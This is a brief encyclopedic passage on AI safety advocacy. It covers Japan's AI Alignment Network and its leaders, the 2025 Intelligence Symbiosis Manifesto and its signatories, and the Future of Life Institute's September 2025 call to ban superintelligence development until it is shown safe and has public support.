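A Japanese organisation, the AI Alignment Network, has since used the word "alignment" in its name. Takahashi chaired the network when he presented his plans in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (2024), and Yamakawa is one of its directors. *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), whose early signatories include the Japanese neural network pioneer Shunichi Amari and the American safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, describes uncontrollable AI as an unprecedented threat and proposes symbiosis with many forms of intelligence, an idea close to Yamakawa's ecosystem. The Future of Life Institute has moved towards prohibition since Asilomar, where the principle was that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. In September 2025, the institute published a call to ban the development of superintelligence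 until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it.
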